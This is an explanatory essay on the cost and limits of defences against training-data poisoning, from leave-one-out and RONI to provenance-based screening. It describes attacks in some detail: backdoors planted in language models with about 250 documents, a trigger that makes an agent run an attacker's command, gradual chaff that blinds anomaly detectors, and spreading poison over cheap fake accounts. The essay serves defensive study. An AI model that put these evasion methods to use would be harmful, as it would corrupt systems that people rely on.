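For large language models, the compute needed for a training run grows faster than the amount of data. Developers usually make the model larger when they have more text, and the compute per token (a word or piece of a word) is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Under one widely used guideline, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the text then also doubles the size of the model, so a run takes four times as much compute. Leave-one-out, which needs one run per document, takes eight times as much because the number of runs also doubles.

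A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, this comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 235 days for one run. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and leave-one-out, with one retraining per document, would take that machine about 167 million years.

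The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may not grow with the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

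Finding each poisoned document therefore takes more compute in a larger corpus. With documents of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's corpus has 12 million documents, or 48,000 for each poisoned one. The largest model's corpus has about 1 million for each poisoned one. A defender testing every document would need about 22 times as many runs per poisoned document for the largest model as for the smallest, and each run would take about 470 times as much compute, so the total compute per poisoned document would be about 10,000 times as high.

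Even then, the tests would probably fail. Removing one of 250 poisoned documents leaves 249, which may well be enough for the attack to work. RONI adds a single document to a small clean sample, and one poisoned document is far fewer than Souly and colleagues used in any successful attack.

They trained each configuration three times and got similar results, but the gibberish attack is simple. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning stage, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

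Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can matter more than this. In their German experiment, the attack worked with about 500 poisoned examples mixed into 100,000 clean ones, but not with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. The attack weakened again when there was so much clean data that training batches averaged less than one poisoned example each.

More complicated behaviour may also take more poison. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, gave the 1.4% success rate mentioned above, and about 500,000 gave 20%. These figures come from single runs, and they count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results cannot show whether the number of documents needed grows with the corpus.

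The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that occurs in ordinary file paths, the attack's success rate after all stages of training rose from 13% for a model with 600 million parameters to 93% for one with 4 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A learned preference may be easier to train away than a backdoor that ordinary training examples never trigger.

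For attacks on general quality, the share of poison is probably the better measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share of the corpus rises. If an attacker needs a fixed share, the number of poisoned documents and the effort of producing them grow with the corpus. The defender needs the same number of tests per poisoned document at any corpus size, but each test takes more compute as the corpus grows.

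## Screening data that keep arriving

When a system keeps collecting data, the defender has to screen in every round. The total computation depends on how much data each test trains on and whether the defender retests points that have already passed.

Let *b* points arrive in each of *T* rounds, and let training on *n* points again take *an* units of work. RONI tests each new point once, against small samples with a fixed total size of *s* points. That makes *bT* tests at a cost of about *as* each, so the total is

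*a* × *s* × *b* × *T*

Suppose the defender instead tests each new point once against everything collected so far. In round *t* the dataset holds *bt* points, so each of that round's *b* tests costs *abt*. The numbers from 1 to *T* add up to about *T*²/2, which gives a total of about

*a* × *b*² × *T*²/2

A more thorough defender retests every stored point in every round. Round *t* then takes *bt* tests at a cost of *abt* each, or *ab*²*t*² altogether. The squares from 1 to *T* add up to about *T*³/3, so the total is about

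*a* × *b*² × *T*³/3

Running the system for twice as long multiplies these totals by two, four and eight respectively. The table shows the effect for an organisation that receives 1,000 messages a week. The fixed samples are three sets of 100 messages, as in Nelson's calibrated version of RONI.

| Screening policy | Messages processed in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Test arrivals once, on fixed samples | 16 million | 31 million |
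| Test arrivals once, on everything collected | 1.4 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Retest everything every week | 48 billion | 380 billion |

With no defence, retraining the filter every week on all its mail would process 1.4 million messages in the first year. RONI multiplies that work by about 11. Over two years the multiple falls to about 6, because the filter's training set keeps growing while RONI's samples stay the same size. Testing each arrival against everything collected takes 1,000 times as much computation as the undefended filter over any period, because each week has 1,000 tests, each as large as the weekly retraining. If the model grows along with its data, as language models usually do, the two larger totals rise with *T*³ and *T*⁴ instead.

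### Keeping up with arrivals

An operator also has to know whether the tests can finish before the next data arrive. The number of machines needed is

arrivals per unit of time × repetitions per test × time per run

Suppose 10,000 records arrive each day, each test takes three repetitions, and each training run takes one minute. If the defender reuses the comparison runs, screening each day's records takes 30,000 machine-minutes, or 500 machine-hours. The defender therefore needs 21 machines running 24 hours a day.

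Twenty-one machines leave only four spare machine-hours a day. If one breaks down for a day, the others fall 20 machine-hours behind, leaving 400 records untested, and all 21 then need five days to catch up. With 20 machines, the backlog would grow by 400 records every day.

The run time stays at one minute only if the training samples stay the same size. If training on one day's records takes one minute, and the defender tests against everything collected, a run on day 100 takes 100 minutes. Screening that day's arrivals then requires 2,084 machines.

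A defender with a backlog can delay each update until the tests finish. A spam filter would then miss new kinds of spam for longer, and a service that updates its model several times a day would lose the benefit of updating so often.

The defender can also test a random sample of the arriving records. If one record in ten is tested, an attack of 100 records leaves about 90 of them untested, but the chance that at least one is tested is above 99.99%. Sampling can therefore reveal an attack, but the defender then has to search the remaining records. It works only if the test can recognise a single poisoned record, which RONI could do for dictionary messages but mostly not for targeted attacks.

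Letting the data through and watching the model's overall accuracy takes the least computation. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that recommendation systems and other services that must update quickly may do this to save computation. An attacker can also push a defender towards this choice by flooding the system with harmless records shortly before sending the poisoned ones.

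### Test results that go out of date

Even a defender who tests every record on arrival learns only what the record contributes at that moment. That contribution depends on the rest of the training set and on the validation set, and both can become unrepresentative of the data the model later handles.

Normal data change over time. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, note that network traffic varies strongly with the time of day and that the requests programs make to an operating system depend on which applications are running. Mail changes too. Suppose a company checks a set of validation messages in January and gains a major customer in June. Poison aimed at the new customer's mail does not measurably reduce the filter's accuracy on the January messages, so the screening accepts it.

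Somebody has to label new messages by hand to keep the validation set current. The defender could avoid this work by adding messages that have already passed the test, but any poisoned messages among them would then affect which later messages pass.

Poison already in the training set can also make further poison look less harmful. In the earlier SpamBayes example, the first attack message containing the word "tender" raises the word's spam score by about 0.016. Once 100 such messages are in the mailbox, the next raises it by only 0.002. The 101st message would therefore appear about one-eighth as harmful to that score as the first in a test against all the mail collected. Testing against a fixed trusted sample avoids this effect because the earlier poison never enters it.

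The opposite can happen when clean data arrive later. The poisoned number lists that Clarke and colleagues used had no visible effect until the training set also contained plenty of clean ones. If a system collected the poisoned lists first, each could pass its test on arrival and the backdoor could appear months later. Catching it would require retesting old data, which takes computation that grows cubically, as calculated above. Tests on single lists would probably still miss it.

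In online learning, the time at which a point arrives also matters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, point out that changing one example in a stream affects every later version of the model. To measure an old example's contribution exactly, the defender has to restore the model from before that example arrived and repeat every later update without it. Doing this for each example in a stream of *T* updates takes about *T*²/2 updates. For a million examples, that is about 500 billion updates, compared with a million to train the original model.

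Attackers can also exploit the order in which data arrive. Wang and Chaudhuri study an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples. In one of their attacks, the attacker alters a block of examples at the beginning to teach the model the wrong rule, then alters others at regular intervals to reinforce it. On four datasets, attacks that took the order into account did significantly more damage than attacks that ignored it. The damage was greater when the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, fell quickly over time, probably because later clean examples then had too little effect to correct the early damage. Few real attackers could know all future data, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

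### Poisoning that increases each week

An attacker can also exploit each model's role in choosing its successor's data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in *Antidote* (2009) with a detector of unusual network traffic, and Nelson's thesis describes the experiments in detail.

The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between 12 major nodes, for denial-of-service attacks. The attacker floods a victim with traffic to make its service unavailable. The detector measures the traffic on every link at five-minute intervals and uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It reports an anomaly if too much of the traffic in an interval does not fit these patterns.

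Before flooding a route, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along it. In the most practical version, the attacker adds more chaff when the link is already busy, which requires seeing only the traffic at the point of entry. The chaff makes traffic on the route vary more, so PCA learns to treat large variations there as normal. The detector is then less likely to flag the flood.

The detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods when trained on clean data. After a week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to make it miss half of the floods after a single week. Such a large sudden rise might attract attention.

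In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increases the traffic a little each week. Each week, the defender uses the current detector to remove every interval it flags as abnormal from the previous week's data, then retrains the detector on the rest. This checks every data point without extra training runs. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that raising traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

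Nelson tested weekly increases in chaff of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 15%, the detector missed more than 70% of floods after three weeks. It rejected a fairly large share of the chaff at first, but the rejection rate fell to about 5% after about a month. With the slower increases, the rate stayed near 5% throughout. Each detector had learned from slightly poisoned data, so it accepted the slightly larger amount of chaff that came next.

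The gradual attack's advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before. It saves the attacker little traffic, since three successive increases of 5% compound to about 16%, close to the 18% needed in a single week.

These gradual attacks used simulated traffic without long-term changes. Nelson had six months of real measurements, but they changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. The detector failed in the simulation even though conditions there were better than it would have in practice. But an attacker on a real network would also have to cope with the changes, and the simulation does not show how easily they could do so.

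Testing single intervals by retraining would probably not help, because a week contains 2,016 intervals and leaving one out hardly changes the patterns PCA finds, especially when many others contain the same chaff.

Comparing whole weeks is more promising. The defender could train one detector on the new week and another on a trusted earlier week, then count how many simulated floods each misses. The defender would have to compare the counts separately for each route. The network has 144 routes, one for each combination of entry and exit points, so if the share of missed floods rises from about 4% to 50% on one route and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

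The defender also has to choose which earlier week's detector to compare the new one with. If each detector may be slightly worse than the previous week's, an attacker can cause the largest permitted loss every week. A tolerance of half a percentage point a week permits a loss of 26 points in a year. Comparing every new detector with the same trusted one prevents this, but ordinary changes in traffic also accumulate, and eventually the defender can no longer tell them from an attack.

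Antidote changes the training method instead of testing the data. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can distort. Antidote uses the median distance from the median, which an attacker cannot shift arbitrarily without controlling half of the data. It also sets its alarm threshold by a method that is less sensitive to extreme values. When the attacker increased traffic by 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the PCA detector missed more than 50%. With weekly increases of 5% and 15%, Antidote got worse for a few weeks, then recovered because it rejected more and more of the chaff. It performed almost as well as ordinary PCA on clean data and required no extra training run for each point.

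The results also depend on the type of detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied the robustness of neural-network detectors that learn online from plant measurements in industrial control systems.

### Damage prepared in advance

The gradual attack on PCA makes the detector worse every week, so a good enough measurement would eventually reveal the attack. Pang and colleagues designed an attack in which the model works almost normally until a single update ruins it.

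Their attack relies on how neural networks learn from batches of data. For each batch, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the model would increase its error on that batch fastest. It then moves the model a short distance the opposite way. If *g*(*B*) is the gradient for the batch and *g*(*V*) the gradient for the validation set, a step of size β changes the validation error by approximately

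−β × *g*(*V*) · *g*(*B*)

The dot product measures how far the gradient on a batch agrees with the gradient on other examples. The two normally point in similar directions, so learning from the batch also improves the model on other examples. During what Pang and colleagues call the accumulative phase, the attacker alters many batches to bring the model into a state where the two gradients conflict for one particular later batch, the trigger batch. The attacker also keeps the validation error within a set limit during this phase. An ordinary update on the trigger batch then makes the model much worse on other examples.

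Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 data for 20,000 updates, reaching 83.38% accuracy. After an accumulative phase of 1,000 poisoned updates, accuracy was still 82.09%. One update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%. Directly poisoning a single batch without the accumulative phase, under the same limit on update size, reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

The preparation worked gradually, although its effect appeared suddenly. In a related test, a clean trigger batch left the model at 84% accuracy after 50 poisoned updates and 42% after 500. When the attacker also poisoned the trigger batch, accuracy was 69% and 16%, respectively.

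These large drops come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send the resulting model updates to a central server. The attacker altered the updates directly, which gives more control than altering training data. When the attacker could change only the images, by at most a tenth of the full brightness range at each pixel, the largest drop was from about 81% to 69%. That result depended on changing a training setting during the attack, which someone who only supplies data would not normally control. Without the change, accuracy fell to 70%. In another experiment, where the attacker altered only 10% of the images in each batch, accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

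A check on each batch would miss the preparation. The 1,000 poisoned updates in the federated experiment lowered accuracy by a total of 1.29 percentage points, which on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is about one extra error per eight updates on average. Even a monitor that tested the model on all of these images after every update could not distinguish such a small loss from normal variation.

Tests on single images would probably fail as well. The attacker calculates each alteration for the model's exact state at that moment, whereas RONI would add the image to a small clean sample and train a new model, which the alteration was not designed to affect. Pang and colleagues did not try a retraining test, but they tried four methods for detecting unusual inputs, which rated images from the accumulative phase as more normal than images from direct poisoning.

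The final update is easier to stop. The defender can apply each update to a copy of the model, measure the copy's accuracy, and adopt it only if accuracy has not fallen sharply. This requires a scoring run for each batch but no retraining, and it would catch a drop from 82% to 28%. However, the test would reject the trigger batch, which was clean in this experiment, after every poisoned batch had already passed. The model would also remain vulnerable, and another batch might cause the same collapse.

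The defender would have to repair the model by restoring a copy saved before the accumulative phase and repeating the later updates without the poisoned ones. The batch test records would not show when the phase began or which updates were poisoned.

The attacker needs to know the model's parameters at every step and which batch will come last. Getting the parameters is fairly easy in federated learning, because the server sends the current model to the participating devices. It would be much harder for an attacker who only submits data to a company's private model.

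Having to follow the model so closely may also reveal the attack. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compare the current model's output for each incoming image with that of an older saved copy, which requires no retraining. They find that the outputs differ more for poisoned images than for clean ones.

### Fixed samples, sliding windows and less frequent retraining

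A defender can limit the total computation by restricting how much data each test uses or how often old data are retested. With fixed samples, the total grows only in proportion to the number of arrivals, but the samples represent past data. Nelson and colleagues gave this as the reason RONI failed against the focused attack, which targets a message that has not yet arrived. As the samples age, they leave out more kinds of new mail.

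A sliding window limits the training set to the last *W* rounds of data. Testing each arrival once against the window takes about *ab*²*WT* of compute, and retesting the whole window every round takes about *ab*²*W*²*T*. Both grow in proportion to time. For 1,000 messages a week and a four-week window, weekly retesting processes about 830 million messages in the first year, compared with 48 billion when the system keeps everything. The window also removes old poison after four weeks, along with useful examples of rare messages.

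Retraining less often saves much computation only if the defender retests stored data. If the defender retrains every *k* rounds instead of every round, there are *k* times fewer retests, and the total computation they require falls to about *ab*²*T*³/(3*k*). Moving from weekly to four-weekly retraining therefore saves three-quarters of this computation, but the total still grows with the cube of time. If the defender tests each point only once against everything collected, retraining less often saves almost nothing, because the defender still tests every new point on a dataset of about the same size.

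A better schedule is to retest everything only when the dataset has doubled. The most recent retest then takes more computation than all the earlier ones combined, and total computation grows with the square of time. In the mail example, retests after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks process about 1.4 billion messages in the first year. The drawback is that the waits between checks get longer, so after week 32 the next full retest is in week 64.

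These policies also affect how much poison an attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov analyse this for a simple detector that reports any new point more than a distance *r* from the average, or centre, of its data. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant point can send other points just inside the boundary. The detector accepts them and adds them to its data, which moves the centre towards the distant point.

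If the detector starts with *n* points and keeps everything, each attack point moves the centre less than the one before, because it joins a larger dataset. The attacker needs about *n*(*e*ᵈ − 1) points to move the centre by *d* times the radius *r*, where *e* is about 2.718. If the detector instead gives each new point a weight of 1/*n* and reduces the weight of the old ones, its effective number of points stays at *n*, and every attack point moves the centre by *r*/*n*. The attacker needs only *nd* points to move the centre the same distance. The table gives the results for *n* = 1,000.

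| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a constant size of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 radii | 22 million | 10,000 |

Limiting the memory therefore reduces the computation needed for screening but also makes poisoning easier. Keeping everything protects the detector but also stops it from adapting, because after ten years a new week of data makes up only about 0.2% of the total. The PCA detector was near the other extreme, since it learned from a single week of data and kept nothing older.

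Retraining this kind of detector less often makes the attacker's task harder. All the points sent between two retrainings have to lie within the current boundary, so together they move the centre by less than one radius, however many there are. Moving it by five radii therefore takes at least six retrainings. Nelson's thesis gives a formula for the minimum number of attack points needed when the detector keeps all its data. With 1,000 initial points and a distance of five radii, the minimum is about 193,000 points over 50 retrainings and more than a million over 10. But retraining less often also means the detector adapts more slowly to legitimate changes, so it raises more false alarms or misses more attacks in the meantime.

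All these figures assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the attacker's share of the data can strictly bound how far the centre moves, even with a limited memory. The legitimate points pull the centre back more strongly the further it moves. If the attacker supplies a share *v* of the points and the detector continues to accept the legitimate ones, this pull balances the attacker's push when the centre has moved by *v*/(1 − *v*) radii. At 10% of the data, that is about a ninth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. To enforce such a limit, the defender has to know which points come from the same sender.

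## Testing data by source instead of point by point

Provenance is the record of where a data point came from, such as its device, account or time of collection. Many systems already record it. A bank knows which account each card payment belongs to, and a sensor network can log which device sent each reading. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use provenance to run one retraining test per source instead of one per data point. They designed the defence for systems that learn online or retrain regularly.

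The defender sorts the data into segments by source, such as the account it came from, and measures the contribution of each segment as a whole. This suits attacks in which the poison comes from a few sources. For example, a fraudster who wants to mislead a bank's fraud detector can misreport payments, but cannot change which account the bank posts them to, and probably controls only a few accounts.

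### With and without trusted data

If the defender has some trusted data, the test works as follows:

1. Sort the untrusted data into segments.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the first segment.
3. Score both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the segment is more accurate, drop the segment for good.
5. Repeat with the next segment and whatever data remain.

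A second version needs no trusted data. The defender randomly assigns half of each segment's points to the training set and half to the validation set. To test a source, the defender trains one model with its training points and one without them, then scores both on the validation set, excluding that source's points. If the source fails, the defender removes its points from both sets.

Baracaldo and colleagues used a small simulation to show why the tested source must be left out of the scoring. Their classifier puts a number *x* in class 1 if it is above a boundary and in class 0 if it is below. They generated 200 clean points, for which the true boundary is 0, and added 10 poisoned points at *x* = 10 and 20 at *x* = 1, all labelled class 0. (The paper gives the total as 240, but these numbers add up to 230.) They put half of the points in the training set and half in the validation set.

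Training on all the data put the boundary at 2.84, and training without the poison put it at −0.20, much closer to the true boundary. But the validation set also contained poisoned points at *x* = 1 with the false label 0, which the worse model predicted and the better model did not. Removing the poison from the training set therefore lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the defender would have kept the source. When the source's points were also excluded from the validation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

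This correction depends on provenance, because without it the defender cannot tell which validation points came from the source under test.

### How much computation it saves

In the procedure Baracaldo and colleagues describe, the defender trains two models for each segment, so *k* segments take 2*k* training runs. Reusing models reduces this to *k* + 1. The first run uses all the data, and each test adds one run that leaves out the segment being tested. If the defender drops that segment, the model trained without it becomes the new comparison model. In the version with trusted data, the last comparison model is also the final model, because it was trained on exactly the segments that passed.

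In the earlier example, 10,000 records arrived each day, each test took three repetitions and each run took one minute. If the records come from 100 accounts, testing by account takes 101 × 3 = 303 runs, or about five hours on one machine. Testing the records one by one required 21 machines running all day.

Counting runs overstates the saving, however, because each run trains on nearly the whole dataset. If no runs are repeated, the provenance defence would process about 1 million records to test 100 accounts. Nelson's calibrated version of RONI, which trains on small samples, would process about 3 million. With more than about 300 accounts, the provenance defence would process more data than RONI.

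The 2017 paper counts retrainings but reports no running times. The same group timed both methods in a follow-up on the Internet of Things (IoT), or networks of connected devices, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They expected RONI to take about *m* times as long, where *m* is the average number of points in a segment. The datasets had 500 to 9,500 points, so *m* would be between 50 and 950 if there were ten devices, as in some of their other experiments. A patent application for the method, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), puts the measured difference at only two- to threefold, probably because each of RONI's many runs used only about 20 training points.

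Grouping can save much more computation when training is random. In the earlier example, detecting a poisoned image that lowered the model's score by one correct label took 3,600 repetitions, because the score had a standard deviation of 20 labels between runs. If a source supplies 100 such images and their effects add up, removing it raises the score by 100 labels. That is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, so one run with the source and one without would usually be enough to detect the effect.

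Testing by source also saves work when data keep arriving. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 messages a week, all from the same 100 senders, and retests every sender each week on all the mail collected so far. This processes about 138 million messages in the first year, compared with 48 billion for retesting every message. Retesting by sender takes about 100 times the work of retraining the filter with no defence, and this ratio stays constant if the number of senders does. If the number of senders grows in proportion to the mail, the total work grows with the cube of time, as it does when every message is retested.

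For systems with many sources, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest drawing 10 to 20 segments at random, training on them with and without the segment under test, and repeating this several times. They propose this because one segment among hundreds may have too little effect to measure, but it also limits the computation. With 15 random segments and three draws, testing a segment means processing 48 times as many records as it contains. Testing 10,000 records then means processing about 480,000, whether the 10,000 come from 100 accounts or 1,000 of equal size.

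### Results against RONI

Baracaldo and colleagues compared the defence with calibrated RONI on simulated devices, giving both methods trusted sets of the same size. They trained support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Every device sent the same number of points, either all honest or all poisoned. They measured the final models' accuracy on a separate set of 5,000 honest points.

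The first attack used artificial data with two features. The attacker took an honest point, switched its label and moved it towards the other class. With ten honest and two dishonest devices, the attack lowered the accuracy of an undefended model by about 20%. The provenance defence needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280, it did almost as well as perfect detection, which would leave only the honest data for training. RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

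The second attack uses damaging examples calculated for a classifier of handwritten digits. The provenance defence helped a great deal with only 90 trusted images and nearly matched perfect detection with 150. RONI needed at least 120 to help at all. But the training set had only 120 images, so a defender with 150 trusted ones could have trained on those instead. The advantage of screening would be clearer if there were too little trusted data to train a good model.

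The next table shows average accuracy under the first attack as the number of compromised devices grows. There are two classes, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Provenance defence | Calibrated RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.44% | 80.18% | 73.47% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.00% | 66.47% | 50.00% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.00% | 67.01% | 50.00% |
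| 50 | 10% | 85.79% | 83.43% | 89.04% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.15% | 73.02% | 50.62% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.00% | 83.25% | 50.00% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.82% | 87.99% | 90.09% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.01% | 72.84% | 52.17% |
| 70 | 50% | 50.00% | 71.97% | 50.00% |

With 10% of devices compromised and 50 points per device, the provenance defence did worse than no defence. The procedure drops a segment if the model is even slightly more accurate without it, so it can discard an honest device's data by chance. Each such mistake removes 50 good points, compared with one for a mistake by RONI.

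The results are also rather uneven. With 50 points per device, the defended model was ten percentage points more accurate when half of the devices were compromised than when 30% were, although more poison should make defence harder. In another experiment, with 100 points per device, neither method helped once half of the devices were compromised. Differences of a few percentage points in the table may therefore mean little, but the gap between guessing and an accuracy of 66% or more is harder to attribute to chance.

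The follow-up adds a threshold to reduce false alarms. The defender randomly picks a segment-sized sample of trusted data, measures the difference in accuracy on the other trusted points between training with and without it, and repeats this 20 times. A source fails only if removing it raises accuracy by more than the average of these differences plus one standard deviation. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would still fail. The defender can raise the threshold to reduce that share, but more poison then gets through. Baracaldo and colleagues report that, with this threshold and 300 trusted points, the defence still improved the model when seven of ten devices were compromised.

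The version without trusted data was much weaker. Against the attack on digits, it did better than leaving the poison in only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

None of these experiments tested targeted or backdoor attacks. If a malicious contractor sends all his messages from one account, the defender can remove them together, so they can't mask one another. But removing them would still make little difference to the model's performance on a general validation set.

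### Weighting sources instead of testing them

The defender can also compare each source directly with a small trusted dataset and then train only one final model. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the difference between source *i* and the trusted data as

*d*ᵢ = the largest value, over all models *h* of the chosen type, of | error of *h* on source *i* − error of *h* on the trusted data |

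If some model does well on the source and badly on the trusted data, or the reverse, *d*ᵢ is large. A source that gives ordinary messages the wrong labels would score high, because a model that fits its labels would misclassify trusted mail. The defender then chooses a weight αᵢ for each source, with all the weights adding up to 1, so as to minimise

Σ αᵢ*d*ᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ² / *m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the number of points from source *i*. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours using many points from many sources, since a model trained on few points is unreliable. A very large λ weights every source by its size, as if the defender trusted them all equally, and a very small one puts all the weight on the most similar source. The defender can choose λ by cross-validation on the trusted data.

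Finding *d*ᵢ takes roughly one small training run on the source's data and the trusted data together. For 10,000 records from 100 accounts and 200 trusted records, these runs process 30,000 records and the final training another 10,000. Retraining with each account left out in turn would process about 1 million. Konstantinov and Lampert found that their method beat both training on everything and training on the trusted data alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried. But the method can penalise an honest source whose data is unusual, such as a branch office whose mail differs from the head office's.

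A theoretical result supports keeping track of sources. If an attacker controls a fixed share of a single dataset, no learning method can guarantee a model close to the best possible one, even with unlimited data. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that such a guarantee is possible when the data come from several known sources and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. It also proves that a defender loses this guarantee by merging the sources into one dataset before training, even with a robust training method. The result offers little protection if an attacker can create enough sources to control half of them.

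### Several sources under one attacker

Baracaldo and colleagues assumed in 2017 that sources act independently. Their follow-up shows that the version without trusted data can fail if two devices cooperate. In a simulation like the earlier one, device A sends 40 points at *x* = 5 with the false label 0, and device B sends 40 at *x* = 2.5 with the same label. Together they push the boundary from 0 to 4.54. Removing A's data moves the boundary back, but B's points in the validation set then count as errors. Measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A appears honest.

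B can also place its points on the far side of the shifted boundary. Removing an honest device then moves the boundary further from the truth, so that B's points count as correct and the defender discards the honest device. In both cases B's points look like ordinary poison, and the test can still detect B. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest rechecking all the other devices whenever one fails, including those already rejected.

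This raises the number of runs from roughly *k* to as many as *k*². If ten of 100 accounts are poisoned and each discovery leads to another full round of tests, the defender needs up to 1,100 runs. If each run is repeated three times at one minute per repetition, testing takes up to 55 hours rather than five. Starting with the sources whose points lie closest to the shifted boundary may expose the cooperating ones early and avoid some of the repeated rounds.

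An attacker who can open new accounts has the easier option of spreading the poison across them. Suppose that 100 honest accounts supply 9,000 records and the attacker supplies 1,000. If the attacker uses one account, the defender needs 102 runs, and one of the tests removes all the poison. If the attacker uses 1,000 accounts with one record each, the defender needs 1,101 runs, and each test of a poisoned account removes only a thousandth of the poison. Testing by source is then the same as leave-one-out for the attacker's data, with the same masking, and it takes almost 11 times as many runs as when the attacker uses one account.

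Fake accounts are cheap on many platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, vendors sell text-message verification for a fake account for an average of $0.08 on Shopify, $0.10 on X and Instagram, and $0.12 on Amazon. At those prices, verifying 1,000 accounts costs about $80 to $120. The real cost may be higher because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Prices also vary by country. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

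Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) describes three types of defence. A trusted authority can certify identities, the system can make participants prove that they have separate resources (by solving puzzles, for instance), or it can use social connections to look for accounts with few links to real people. For federated learning, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes limits on how many new participants may join in each round. If a service accepted only ten new accounts a day, an attacker would need 100 days to create 1,000, but honest users would have to wait too.

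*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) presents another option, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose model updates are unusually similar. An attacker can make the fake participants less alike, but then needs more of them. At one setting that escaped detection, the attack needed at least ten fakes for every honest participant opposing it, whereas without the defence the fakes only had to outnumber the honest participants.

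The provenance defence could treat all accounts opened in the same week as one segment. A single test would then measure the combined damage from the 1,000 fake accounts. However, discarding the segment would also remove data from any honest people who joined that week, and an attacker could spread the accounts across many segments by opening them gradually over a year.

### Honest and poisoned data from the same source

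In the experiments, each device sent either only honest data or only poisoned data. A real attacker might take over an account with years of ordinary use, or send useful data to hide the poison. Suppose that each honest message raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, each poisoned message lowers it by 0.05, and the effects add up. An account with 84 honest messages and 16 poisoned ones then contributes +0.04 points and passes the test. Replacing one honest message with a poisoned one lowers the contribution to −0.02 points, so the account fails and the defender loses 83 honest messages along with the 17 poisoned ones.

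Dividing the data more finely helps if the poison arrived at one time. The defender can treat each account's data from each week as a separate segment, so that a takeover in June does not affect the data from May. For 100 accounts over a year, this makes 5,200 segments instead of 100, with less data in each.

The type of provenance used to sort the data also matters. If attackers exploit a fault in one version of a sensor's built-in software, sorting by device spreads the poison over many segments, while sorting by software version gathers it into one. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues list many other ways to sort, including by location, network address and the person who labelled the data. A defender who does not know how the attack works may have to try several, each with its own set of training runs.

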